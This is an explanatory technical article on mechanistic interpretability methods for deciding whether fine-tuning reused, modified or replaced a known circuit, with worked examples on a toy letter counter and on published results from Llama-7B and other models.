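# How to Score Whether Fine-Tuning Reused or Replaced a Known Circuit

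## What does it mean to call a circuit reused, modified or replaced?

Fine-tuning is the further training of a neural network that has already learned from a larger body of data. It adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Checking whether the model's answers have changed is easier than establishing what changed inside it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain a network's behaviour through its internal parts, often describe the internal changes in terms of circuits. A circuit is a subset of a model's parts and connections that carries out a given task. If the base model (the model before fine-tuning) had a circuit for some task, that circuit is usually called reused if the fine-tuned model still uses it, modified if the model uses an altered version of it, and replaced if the model does the task with something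 else. Researchers use several tests to decide which term applies, and the tests can give different results for the same model.

### Components, edges and circuits

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. A layer usually contains several attention heads, which move information between token positions, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block, which processes each position separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gave the description that most later work has adopted. Every head and every MLP block takes its input from the residual stream, a running sum that does no processing itself, and adds its output back into that sum.

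Because outputs add up, any component can affect any later one, even many layers away. One can therefore draw the model as a graph. The nodes are the components, usually attention heads and MLP blocks, and an edge runs from each component to every later component that its output reaches. Even GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, has 32,491 edges by the count in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024).

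A circuit is a small part of this graph. The best-known example is in *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studies how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The paper traces the answer, "Mary", mostly to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some of these heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and others copy the remaining name to the output.

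### A head that counts letters

A much smaller circuit shows the difficulty. Suppose a model receives a start marker followed by a string of letters and must output the number of times "a" occurs. One attention head and one MLP block can do this. The head outputs a weighted average of the values at the positions it attends to, so it cannot add them up directly. Instead, it attends equally to the start marker and every "a", and to nothing else. The marker has value 1 and each "a" has value 0, so with n occurrences of "a" the average is 1/(n + 1), which the MLP block converts back into n. On the string "bacbab", the head outputs 1/3 and the MLP block converts this to 2, the correct count.

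The example simplifies a model from *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (2024). Jain, Kirk and colleagues compiled the model from a short counting program and then fine-tuned it. Nobody has to discover the circuit because they built it in.

To test whether a component matters, researchers ablate it, which means removing its contribution and seeing what the model does without it. Of the three common forms, zero ablation sets the component's output to 0, mean ablation sets it to its average over many inputs, and resample ablation sets it to its value on some other input. In the letter counter, no string makes the head output 0, so zero ablation gives the MLP block a number it was not built to handle, and the block's answer could be anything. Wang and colleagues object to zero ablation for a similar reason, that 0 is an arbitrary value and later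 components may rely on the average as a kind of constant. Mean ablation gives the block the same number for every string, so the model always gives the same count. If resample ablation uses the head's output on "aacaba", which is 1/5, the model answers 4 for "bacbab".

Activation patching is the same operation with a different purpose, namely to find out which component carries a piece of information. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, lay it out as three runs:

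1. Run the model on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and store what each component outputs.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in".
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but give one component the output it had in the clean run.

If "Paris" comes back in the third run, that component helps carry the answer. In the letter counter, restoring the head's 1/3 while the model processes "aacaba" changes the answer from 4 to 2. In real models, the size of the effect can depend on how the prompt is corrupted. When Zhang and Nanda searched for the layers that recall facts in GPT-2 XL, corrupting the prompt with random noise gave a peak two to five times as high as swapping in a similar subject did.

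Both methods also work on a single edge. Because the residual stream is a sum, one can subtract a component's output from the input of one later component and add the replacement there, leaving every other path unchanged. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) does this for Mamba, a language model that is not a transformer.

### What fine-tuning does to the weights

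Jain and colleagues use "fine-tuning" to mean continued training on a smaller dataset, often with update steps ten to a thousand times smaller than in the original training. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. The weight change is the fine-tuned weight matrix minus the base weight matrix.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, restricts what that matrix can be. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze the base matrix W₀ and train two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is the weight change:

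W = W₀ + BA

If B has r columns and A has r rows, the weight change BA has rank at most r, so it responds to at most r independent directions in its input. A square matrix of GPT-3's width, 12,288, has about 151 million entries, while a LoRA of rank 2 trains only 49,152 numbers. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two can be enough. After training, one can add BA to W₀, and the resulting model runs exactly like any other fine-tuned model.

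Neither method comes with instructions about circuits. Training lowers the error on the fine-tuning data, and usually many different weight changes would do that.

### Five outcomes

Suppose someone fine-tunes the letter counter to count "b" on strings in which "b" always occurs one more time than "a". For example, "bacbab" has two "a"s and three "b"s. This training could produce at least three different models, all of which answer 3 for that string.

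In the first, training makes the head attend to the marker and to every "b". The head now outputs 1/4, which the MLP block converts to 3. Only the weights that determine where the head attends have to change. Elhage and colleagues showed that where a head attends is separable from what it writes once it attends there, so the rest of the circuit can stay the same.

In the second, the head still counts "a", the block still produces 2, and a later MLP block adds 1. Jain and colleagues call a small learned change like this, placed on top of an existing ability, a wrapper. This one gives the right answer only when the string has exactly one more "b" than "a". On "aaab" the model answers 4, although the correct count of "b" is 1.

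In the third case, a previously idle head learns to attend to the marker and every "b". It writes its result to a direction in the residual stream that the old head does not use, and the MLP block's input weights change so that the block reads that direction. The old head still outputs 1/3, but nothing downstream uses that output.

Now suppose training continues on the original task. The base model might make mistakes on long strings, because 30 and 31 occurrences of "a" give 1/31 and 1/32, which differ by only 0.001. Further training could lead many more heads to write the same signal, with the MLP block adjusting to the larger sum. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) reports something similar in Llama-7B, a language model from Meta. In the base model, a circuit of 72 heads tracks which object is in which box. After fine-tuning on arithmetic,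 the circuit has about 175 heads and roughly contains the old one.

The counting could also move to another head. A second head starts counting "a" and writes to the same direction the old head used, while the old head's weights drift until it contributes nothing. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, saw changes of this sort during original training rather than fine-tuning, which shows that heads can lose and gain roles in this way. In Pythia-160M, one head that copied names stopped doing so after about 30 billion tokens. Late in training, the main head for finding the next item in a sequence lost that role as another head gained it. Performance stayed steady, and so did the overall algorithm for the name task, as far as they could measure.

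### Four things that can survive

These outcomes differ in which of four things the fine-tuned model shares with the base model: the components that the answer depends on, the connections between them, the computation they carry out, and the weights inside them. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) asks what it could mean for two separately trained models to have "the same" circuit and arrives at a similar list: the circuits may match in position, in their relations to other components, in function, in their place in weight space, or in when they appear during training. A head's number within its layer is arbitrary across separately trained models, but a fine-tuned model starts from the base model's weights, so it makes sense to ask about the same head. The moved count is a reason not to assume that this head keeps the same function.

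Here, a connection counts as surviving if what passes along it still affects the answer. Its presence alone isn't enough, because fine-tuning never removes an edge from the architecture.

| Outcome | Components in use | Connections in use | Computation | Weights of the old circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-aimed head | The same two | The same | Counts "b" instead of "a" | Head's attention weights changed |
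| Added constant | The same two, plus a later block | The same, plus one | Counts "a", then adds 1 | Unchanged |
| New head | New head, same MLP block | Old head's connection unused | Answer comes from counting "b" | Old head unchanged, block's input weights changed |
| Recruited heads | The same two, plus many heads | The same, plus many | Counts "a" | Head nearly unchanged, block adjusted |
| Moved count | Different head, same MLP block | Same pattern, from a different head | Counts "a" | Old head changed, block unchanged |

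Whether the re-aimed head and the moved count qualify as reuse depends on the definition. If "reused" means that the same components do the work, the re-aimed head was reused and the moved count is a replacement. If it means that the model still computes the number of "a"s, the labels swap. Two people could therefore disagree about the labels without either being wrong about the model. With the new head, the disagreement is between measurements. Comparing weights would show that the old head is intact, but ablating it would show that the answer no longer depends on it.

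Even one entry in the table can depend on how loosely the computation is described. The re-aimed head no longer counts "a", but it counts another letter in the same way, so a looser description would mark the computation as preserved. For components, the choice is how finely to divide the model, and a circuit that looks stable in coarse units may not be stable in finer ones. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for single examples of a task and measured how much of each consisted of parts that recur in at least half of the examples. With heads and MLP blocks as the units, the median was 88.6% under one of their two methods. With individual neurons inside the MLP blocks, it was 3.9%.

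Weights are perhaps the least direct guide, because what a component does also depends on its input. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, studied why language models drop a correct answer when the prompt hints at a wrong one. In multiple-choice tests on most of their models, a few attention heads carried much of the effect, and those heads already existed before the model was trained as an assistant. Copying the base model's query and output weights for these heads back into the assistant barely changed how often it dropped a correct answer. But swapping attention patterns in six layers just below the key heads, between the checkpoints before and after a final stage of reinforcement learning, transferred 61% to 73% of the difference in the hint's effect. Both "reused" and "modified" are fair descriptions of this circuit, because the heads stayed but something upstream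 changed how strongly the model used them.

### What a forecast has to say

A forecast here is a probability, stated before fine-tuning begins, that the circuit will be reused. For the letter counter, it might be 0.8. The forecaster may look at the base model, the fine-tuning data and the training method, but not at the result.

Such a number needs a criterion, and any attempt to predict mechanisms uses one, even if nobody discusses it. *Beyond Static Interpretability* (2026) tries to predict a model's circuit after fine-tuning from its parameters before fine-tuning. One of its measures is the overlap between the highest-ranked components in the predicted circuit and those in the circuit of the fully fine-tuned model. This is a reasonable test, but it rewards naming the right components. A forecaster might correctly predict that the letter counter would go on counting "a" in the same way,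 but expect it to keep its old head. If the count moved to a different head, that forecaster would score badly.

The forecaster also has to specify which training the forecast covers. The added constant is possible only because the strings have a fixed gap between "a" and "b", so 0.8 might be sensible for that dataset and far off for one with random strings. The criterion needs a threshold too, for instance that ablating the old head after fine-tuning will cut accuracy by at least half. Unless the forecaster fixes all of this in advance, whoever checks the forecast can choose a test after seeing the result, and in a case like the moved count, that choice alone determines whether 0.8 was a good forecast.

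## How can the true circuit be known, before and after fine-tuning?

A forecast about a circuit is hard to check if nobody is sure what the circuit was originally. Nobody is sure for most language models, because researchers infer circuits from experiments that can miss some parts and include others that do not matter. It is easier to start with a model whose circuit is already known. Researchers can make one by translating a program directly into weights, or by training a network until its internal steps match a program's.

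### Compiling a program into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler for programs in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Some RASP operations work on each position separately, for example to check whether a token is "x", and Tracr turns each of these into an MLP block. Others select certain positions and average a value over them, and each of these becomes an attention head. Tracr orders these components so that each comes after the ones it depends on, and it gives every variable in the program its own directions in the residual stream.

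No two variables share a direction, so we can read off what the model has computed at each layer. One compiled model computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". Of the 14 dimensions in its residual stream, 12 hold the input, one marks whether the current token is "x", and one holds the fraction.

Compiled models are less realistic than trained ones. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) points out that most weights in a compiled model are zero, and that some components consist entirely of zeros. If the weights that read into a component and the weights that write out of it are all zero, their gradients are zero too, so training leaves them unchanged (bias terms aside). A spare head of this kind could never take over the count in the letter counter, which would inflate the accuracy of forecasts of reuse.

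Very little training is also enough to remove the certainty that compiling provides. To make their models more realistic, Lindner and colleagues trained a single matrix to compress the residual stream, freezing all the other weights and penalising any departure from the compiled model's layer outputs. A model that sorts numbers still got nearly every answer right, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original ones stayed around 0.8, where 1 would mean the same direction. The compiled model had stored each token's target position as a vector with one dimension per position. The compressed model seemed to store it as a single number, so the compiler's labels no longer described the model exactly.

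### Training a network to match a program

The other approach, interchange intervention training, starts with an ordinary network and assigns each variable of a program to some of the network's components. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, then train the network on swaps, a form of activation patching. They run the network on a base input, but replace the activations of the components assigned to one variable with the activations those components have on a source input. They make the same swap in the program and penalise the network if the two outputs differ.

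In the letter counter, the variable is the number of "a"s, and its assigned component is the attention head. When the base input is "bacbab" and the source is "aacaba", the program answers 4 after the swap, so the network should too.

Let P be the program, N the network, V a variable, and Π(V) the components assigned to V. Let Swap(P, b, s, V) be the program's output on b when V takes its value from s, and likewise for the network. The loss is

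Swap loss = Σ over b, s of Loss( Swap(P, b, s, V), Swap(N, b, s, Π(V)) )

where Loss is an ordinary measure of the difference between two outputs, such as cross-entropy. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) counts matches instead:

IIA = share of pairs (b, s) for which Swap(N, b, s, Π(V)) = Swap(P, b, s, V)

A network can get every answer right and still score below 100%. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a network that computes AND with two hidden units, one for each input:

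h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂

h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1, which is correct for all four inputs. When it runs on (1, 1) with h₁ taken from (1, 0), the program still outputs "true", because the first input is 1 in both cases. The network gets 0.45 + 0.55 = 1, which is not above 1, and outputs "false". There are 32 possible swaps, 16 for each hidden unit, and the network's output differs from the program's on six of them, so its IIA is 81.25%. A single update on the swap loss fixed all six without changing the network's outputs when nothing is swapped.

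When the swap loss is zero, the program correctly describes how the assigned components respond to swaps. However, training never intervenes on components that have no assignment, and these may affect the answer too. Gupta and colleagues found that they often did. Their stricter version of the method adds a penalty for this. If U is a component without an assignment and y(b) is the correct answer for b, the extra term is

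Strictness loss = Σ over b, s of Loss( y(b), Swap(N, b, s, U) )

The matching measure, strict interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of pairs for which swapping U leaves the output unchanged:

SIIA = share of pairs (b, s) for which Swap(N, b, s, U) = N(b)

In the letter counter, replacing a spare head's value on "bacbab" with its value from "aacaba" should leave the answer at 2. A third loss term rewards correct answers when no values are swapped.

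### How well do the trained circuits hold up?

InterpBench is a collection of 86 small transformers that Gupta and colleagues trained in this way. The program is a compiled Tracr model for 85 of them and a simplified version of the name-completion circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small for the last. The trained networks have up to four heads per layer, while the compiled models usually have one or two, so some heads are spare. Most of the networks took one to eight hours to train on one GPU.

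The main evaluation covers 16 of the compiled tasks, and the networks for those tasks reached 100% on both accuracy measures on held-out data. The other networks came close, including one that counts "a", like the letter counter, and has an IIA of 100% and an SIIA of 99.94%.

Gupta and colleagues then resampled one component at a time. In 11 of the 16 networks, resampling any circuit component changed the answer every time. Resampling a component outside the circuit changed at most 9% of answers in any network. Mean ablation separated the two groups about as cleanly, but zero ablation did not. In one network, zeroing the median component outside the circuit changed 75% of the answers. The strictness loss only prevents variation in the output of a component outside the circuit from affecting the answer, so the network can still rely on that output as a constant. Wang and colleagues saw this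 risk in zero ablation.

Removing everything outside the circuit at once also disrupted the networks more than removing one part at a time. After mean ablation, accuracy on the 14 classification tasks ranged from 63% to 100%. On one of the two numerical tasks, accuracy fell to zero when a shift of 0.05 counted as a changed answer, but was 84% with a tolerance of 0.25. So a circuit can fail a standard faithfulness test even though it was deliberately trained into the network. Training for these 16 networks had intervened on only one component outside the circuit at a time. For most of the later networks, each update intervened on a random half of those components together, to prevent them from learning to compensate for one another.

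Strictly trained networks have weights that look much more natural than those of compiled networks. On one task, Gupta and colleagues measured the KL divergence between each network's weight distribution and that of an ordinarily trained network. It was 0.16 for the strictly trained network and 6.87 for the compiled one, where 0 means identical distributions. But the strictly trained networks also had very small gradients, possibly because training had continued until both accuracies were perfect. Fine-tuning uses gradients, so it may start differently in these networks than in ordinary ones.

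The method does not always succeed either. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) reports an attempt to add 30 tasks to the collection, in which networks for 21 tasks failed to reproduce their program's behaviour and one program did not compile in time. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes one network of this type that has six layers with four heads each and took 70 hours to train on an H100 processor. Known circuits therefore come mostly from programs that are easy to train into a network.

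### What discovery methods miss

Researchers can use a known circuit to grade methods for finding unknown ones. Gupta and colleagues graded five such methods on the 16 main networks. Each method's score was the chance that it ranks a random edge in the circuit above a random edge outside it.

ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery) did best overall. It works backwards from the output and drops each edge whose removal changes the output by less than a threshold. The table compares the other four methods with ACDC. The third column gives the chance that a randomly chosen ACDC score is higher than a randomly chosen score from the other method, so 50% would mean no difference.

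| Method | How it chooses | Chance that ACDC scores higher | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients | Averages gradients over several points to estimate each edge's effect | 56% | 0.10 |
| Subnetwork probing on edges | Learns which edges to keep by gradient descent | 54% | 0.03 |
| Subnetwork probing on components | Learns which components to keep | 74% | 0.0004 |
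| Edge attribution patching | Estimates every edge's effect from one gradient | 91% | 0.00006 |

Earlier tests, mostly on circuits worked out by hand, had not clearly shown whether ACDC or subnetwork probing performs better. ACDC also tended to score higher on the compiled models than on the trained ones, so a method's scores on compiled models probably overstate how well it works on trained models.

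These errors also affect any later judgment about fine-tuning. Suppose the known circuit has ten edges, fine-tuning changes none of them, and a discovery method finds 80% of a circuit's edges. The method finds eight of the ten in the fine-tuned model, so fine-tuning appears to have removed two. Running the same method on the base model would reveal its usual error rate, but that rate may change after fine-tuning. Large language models have no known circuit to correct the methods against, and the methods also disagree with each other on these models.

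### Knowing the answer after fine-tuning

Everything so far concerns the base model, but a forecast is about the fine-tuned one. Strict training makes spare components constant only on the task's own inputs. If it used strings of "a", "b" and "c", a spare head may respond to "d" in any way, so the guarantee would not cover fine-tuning data that contains "d", even before the first update. Once fine-tuning with an ordinary loss begins, nothing keeps the spare heads constant even on the old strings. Compiled models have the same problem, as the compression experiment showed, and Jain and colleagues had to investigate how fine-tuning had changed their compiled models.

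One could guarantee reuse by freezing a compiled letter counter completely and training only a new MLP block placed after it. The old head is the only component that brings in information from other positions, so anything the new block learns about the rest of the string must build on the count of "a". Freezing the old circuit is not enough on its own, because frozen components can receive different inputs and later components may not use their output. To guarantee replacement, one could fix the old head's output at zero and train newly initialised heads to do the task. Both designs follow from how the models work, but neither appears to have been published as a test of reuse.

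Another option is to train the second model towards a chosen circuit. After strict training on "a", one could continue strict training on "b" and assign the new count either to the old head, which would give the re-aimed head from the earlier table, or to a different head, which would give the new head. This also seems to be only a possible design, although each half has a published precedent.

Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, to label the logical relation between two sentences, and used the swap loss to place one intermediate variable in a chosen layer. Accuracy and IIA were both close to 100% from layer 6 upwards. Training on extra examples without the swap loss also gave perfect accuracy, but very low IIA. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes how to build networks that do the same task by different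 known mechanisms. The procedure learns several programs for the task and trains networks to match them, but each network starts from random weights rather than from a base model with a known circuit.

Researchers can also edit the weights by hand. If they changed the letter counter's attention weights so that the head attends to "b", they would know the resulting circuit exactly, because every other weight in a compiled model is also known. Published work has made known edits to larger models, but in those models only the edit is known. In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) used MEMIT, a method that changes a stored fact by a low-rank update to selected MLP layers. For example, they changed the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome in Gemma-2-2B, a Google language model. They compared the two versions with a cross-layer transcoder, a separate network that approximates the MLP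 blocks with a large set of more interpretable features.

Some of the new features appeared at the last token of "Eiffel Tower" in layers 7 to 10, within the range of layers that MEMIT edits. However, across 500 edits, about 94% of the features in the edited model's graph counted as newly appeared. The share fell to 14% once Friedman and Song discounted changes no larger than those on prompts about unedited facts. The transcoder also became less accurate after the edits. Its replacement score, one measure of how well it accounts for the model, fell by a median of about 0.3 on prompts about the edited fact and hardly changed on prompts about other facts. Retraining the transcoder on the edited model did not restore the score. Part of an apparent change in a circuit can therefore come from the transcoder rather than the model.

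Pairs of models built in these ways are better for testing criteria than for testing forecasters. If ablation labels the frozen letter counter "replaced", ablation is being used incorrectly. But a forecaster who knows which weights are frozen has nothing to predict, and one who doesn't know is predicting the result of an unusual kind of training. To test forecasts of ordinary fine-tuning, one has to let training run freely and then determine whether the circuit was reused or replaced.

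### Checking every subcircuit

In a tiny network, one can find the true circuit by testing every subset of connections. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each and one output to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one input is true. The network has 18 connections, so there are 2¹⁸ = 262,144 ways to keep some and remove the rest. GPT-2 small has tens of thousands of edges, far too many for this kind of search. Searching a tiny network before and after fine-tuning would show exactly whether the old circuit still works on its own, but it appears that no one has tried this design either.

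A partial version is feasible in language models if the circuit is small enough. *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) shrinks circuits by further training. Each round removes the edges that seem to matter least and trains a LoRA adapter to reproduce the original model's outputs through the remaining edges. If task accuracy or general language ability drops too much, the procedure undoes the round and tries a smaller cut. In 19 runs the final circuit had at most 13 edges, and Senthil Kumar tested every subset of those edges. Eleven of the 19 circuits contained no smaller circuit that worked. In the worst case, the procedure kept 12 edges when three were enough.

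Testing subsets is necessary because removing one part at a time can make unnecessary parts seem essential. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes between circuits in which every single part is needed and circuits that remain minimal even when several parts may be removed together. Suppose one block in the letter counter adds 1 to the count and a later block subtracts 1. Removing either block makes the answer wrong, but removing both leaves it correct. Even testing every subset of the circuit already found cannot rule out that a different circuit elsewhere in the model would work equally well.

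### If several subcircuits pass

For the XOR network, the complete search found 85 subcircuits that gave perfect answers on their own. Some of these may be the same small circuit with unneeded parts attached, but Méloux and colleagues report that preferring the simplest candidate did not narrow the candidates to one explanation. They also used swaps to test two different algorithms for XOR, and found 159 ways to match one or the other to the network's units with an IIA of 100%. Both algorithms passed, so a perfect IIA does not prove that the network runs one algorithm rather than another.

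When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, up to about four functions. These toy networks have only two inputs, so an explanation has little behaviour to match, and nobody can run the same count on a language model. Still, in a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

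Even two alternative circuits in a language model could affect a verdict. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls a circuit faithful if its accuracy is at most a small amount ε below the full model's, and says a model has strong non-uniqueness if two faithful circuits share only a small proportion of their edges. A discovery method that returns one circuit could pick one of these before fine-tuning and the other afterwards. Fine-tuning would then appear to have replaced the circuit, even though both had been there all along.

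For the base model, strict training removes much of this ambiguity. If resampling a component always changes the answer, a circuit without that component will normally fail. But this only holds for whole heads and MLP blocks. Gupta and colleagues did not constrain what happens inside a head, so a head that carries the count could use where it attends, what it copies, or both. Testing whether fine-tuning changed only the attention weights would require a base model with a more detailed known circuit.

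After ordinary fine-tuning, it can again be unclear which whole components belong to the circuit. If every circuit that passes the tests includes the old head, there is a good case for calling the head reused, and if none does, for calling it replaced. If only some do, the tests have not settled the question, and a forecast of 0.8 cannot be scored without a further rule. The share of passing circuits that include the head does not settle it either, because adding unneeded parts to a circuit can create many more variants without changing what the model does. Forecasting how much ablating the old head will reduce accuracy avoids the problem, because the drop can be measured even if the model has no single true circuit.

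## Does the fine-tuned model still depend on the old circuit?

If ablating the old circuit makes the fine-tuned model fail, the model probably still uses it. Researchers usually pair this experiment with its reverse, keeping the old circuit and ablating everything else. Both experiments use the base model's list of components instead of searching for a new circuit, so a discovery method cannot make an unchanged circuit look different.

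### Keeping the circuit, then removing it

Let M be the fine-tuned model and C the base model's circuit. The test has four steps:

1. Measure the fine-tuned model's accuracy on the task. Call it F(M).
2. Ablate every component outside C and measure accuracy again. Call it F(C).
3. Restore everything, then ablate only C. Call the result F(M without C).
4. Instead of C, ablate a random set R from outside C, with as many heads and as many MLP blocks as C has. Call the result F(M without R).

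Two ratios summarise the results. Prakash and colleagues use the first, and the second comes from Li and Subramani:

Faithfulness = F(C) / F(M)

Necessity = [F(M without R) − F(M without C)] / F(M)

The score uses a random set for comparison because removing any large part of a network does some damage. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly when intact, 70% without the random set and 10% without the circuit. The circuit's necessity is (0.70 − 0.10)/0.80 = 0.75. Removing a single random set may do unusually little damage, so it is safer to draw many. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares each of its 75 circuits with 100 random sets of edges of the same size, and every circuit ranks above all of its random sets.

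High scores on both measures are good evidence of reuse, and low scores on both are good evidence of replacement. Mixed results are harder to interpret, and they occur even in the letter counter, whose old circuit has only one head and one MLP block. The table shows the test results for the five fine-tuned letter counters described earlier, using mean ablation. "Fails" means that the model gives wrong answers on most strings.

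| Outcome | Only the old circuit kept | Old circuit ablated | Only the old head ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-aimed head | Correct | Fails | Fails |
| Added constant | Correct | Fails | Fails |
| New head | Fails | Fails | No effect |
| Recruited heads | Fails | Fails | Small effect |
| Moved count | Fails | Fails | No effect |

Ablating the whole circuit gives the same result in every row, because all five models still need the MLP block. Only ablating the head on its own shows which models still use it. It is therefore worth measuring necessity for parts of a circuit as well as for the whole.

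The added constant passes the first test because its later block writes 1 for every string, so the average is also 1 and mean ablation leaves it unchanged. Zero ablation would delete the 1, and the old circuit would then output 2 for "bacbab" when the correct count of "b" is 3.

### Which object is in the box?

The entity-tracking study by Prakash and colleagues was an early use of the faithfulness test on fine-tuned language models. Each prompt describes seven boxes, labelled with random letters, with one object in each. It lists them, as in "The apple is in box F, the computer is in Box Q", and ends with "Box F contains the". The model should answer "apple". Picking one of the seven objects at random would be right 14% of the time.

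The study covers Llama-7B and three models fine-tuned from it. Vicuna-7B was trained on user-shared conversations, Goat-7B on arithmetic data with LoRA, and FLoat-7B on the same arithmetic data with full fine-tuning. Both arithmetic models track boxes much better than Llama-7B does, even though their fine-tuning data has nothing to do with boxes.

Prakash and colleagues found the circuit in Llama-7B with path patching, a form of activation patching that changes only what one component passes to another. They began with the heads that most directly affect the answer, then found the heads that feed those, and so on. This gave 90 heads, and 72 remained after they dropped those that contributed less than 1% to the circuit's performance. The circuit includes each head only at a particular token position.

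They then mean-ablated all other heads in each of the four models and measured accuracy on 500 prompts. As a control, they did the same with ten random circuits that had the same number of heads at each position.

| Model | Fine-tuning | Full model | Old circuit only | Random circuits | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
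| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, LoRA | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.01 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, full | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.01 | 0.88 |

Prakash and colleagues conclude that Vicuna-7B uses roughly the same circuit as Llama-7B, and that the arithmetic models use that circuit plus additional components. Random circuits with the same number of heads get almost nothing right, which supports this conclusion.

Two features of the design make the result weaker than it looks. All MLP blocks stay in place throughout, so the old circuit's accuracy includes the effect of any important change that fine-tuning made to those blocks. The table also contains no test of whether Goat-7B needs the old heads. Prakash and colleagues did remove groups of heads, but the groups came from the 72-head circuit in Llama-7B and from a larger circuit, found in Goat-7B itself, in Goat-7B. The old heads are therefore enough to recover most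 of Goat-7B's accuracy, but the experiments don't measure how much accuracy it would lose without them.

Faithfulness can also exceed 1, so it is not strictly a share of the full model's accuracy. When Prakash and colleagues kept only Goat-7B's larger circuit in Llama-7B, accuracy rose from 0.66 to 0.77, a faithfulness of 1.17. They suspect that some of the ablated heads make the correct answer less likely. A score of 0.89 may therefore combine losses from removing helpful heads with gains from removing harmful ones.

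### Three percentages from the same model

Goat-7B's accuracies can support quite different statements about reuse:

Share of performance = 0.73 / 0.82 = 0.89

Share of performance above chance = (0.73 − 0.14) / (0.82 − 0.14) = 0.87

Share of improvement = (0.73 − 0.66) / (0.82 − 0.66) = 0.44

The first is the proportion of the fine-tuned model's accuracy that the old heads can produce without the other heads. The second is the same proportion after subtracting chance accuracy from both scores. The correction hardly matters here, but it can matter a lot when there are only two possible answers. If a full model scores 0.80 on true-or-false questions and its old circuit scores 0.60, the circuit has 75% of the model's accuracy but only a third of its accuracy above chance.

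0.14 may not be the right number to subtract. The random circuits scored about 0, because a badly damaged model doesn't have to name any of the seven objects. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) subtracts the score that remains when everything is ablated. If we use the random circuits' 0.01 as that score, Goat-7B's share is 0.89 again.

The third measure is the old circuit's share of the improvement from fine-tuning. Goat-7B gained 16 percentage points over Llama-7B, but the old circuit on its own gained only 7, a share of 0.44, so more than half of the improvement needs heads outside the circuit. For FLoat-7B, the share is 0.38. If the threshold for reuse is one half, Goat-7B passes on the first two measures and fails on the third.

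The share of improvement is also the least reliable of the three, because it divides one small difference by another. With 500 prompts, each accuracy has a standard error of about 2 points, which is large next to a gain of 7. For Vicuna-7B, which improved by only one point, the formula gives a meaningless −1. The share is useful only when fine-tuning has clearly changed performance.

### Circuits that every task needs

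A random control cannot rule out that the model needs the old circuit for almost everything it does. Li and Subramani tested this with six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, name completion, questions about the colours of objects, and easy and hard science questions. They used five models with two to four billion parameters, including Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, along with each model's instruction-tuned version.

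For each of 1,000 examples per task, they estimated how much every head and MLP block mattered and kept the top 10%. The task's circuit consisted of the components that appeared in at least half of these lists. They then zero-ablated the circuit on 200 new examples and compared the damage with that from a random set of the same size and composition. They also ablated the circuits of the other five tasks, which gives a second measure:

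Specificity gap = drop from ablating the task's own circuit − average drop from ablating the other tasks' circuits

Li and Subramani repeated the experiment with individual MLP neurons as the units, with a second method of estimating importance called relevance patching, and with mean ablation. Each cell in the table gives the zero-ablation result followed by the mean-ablation result, both averaged over models and tasks.

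| Units | Method | Necessity | Specificity gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | Integrated gradients | 0.56 / 0.59 | 0.7 / 1.6 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | Relevance patching | 0.11 / 0.14 | 5.4 / 6.9 |
| Neurons | Integrated gradients | 0.49 / 0.49 | 29.4 / 36.1 |
| Neurons | Relevance patching | 0.50 / 0.45 | 26.8 / 30.7 |

In the first row, ablating a task's own circuit hurts far more than ablating random sets of components, but only slightly more than ablating another task's circuit. The circuits share many components, most of them MLP blocks. In Llama 3.2 3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLP blocks.

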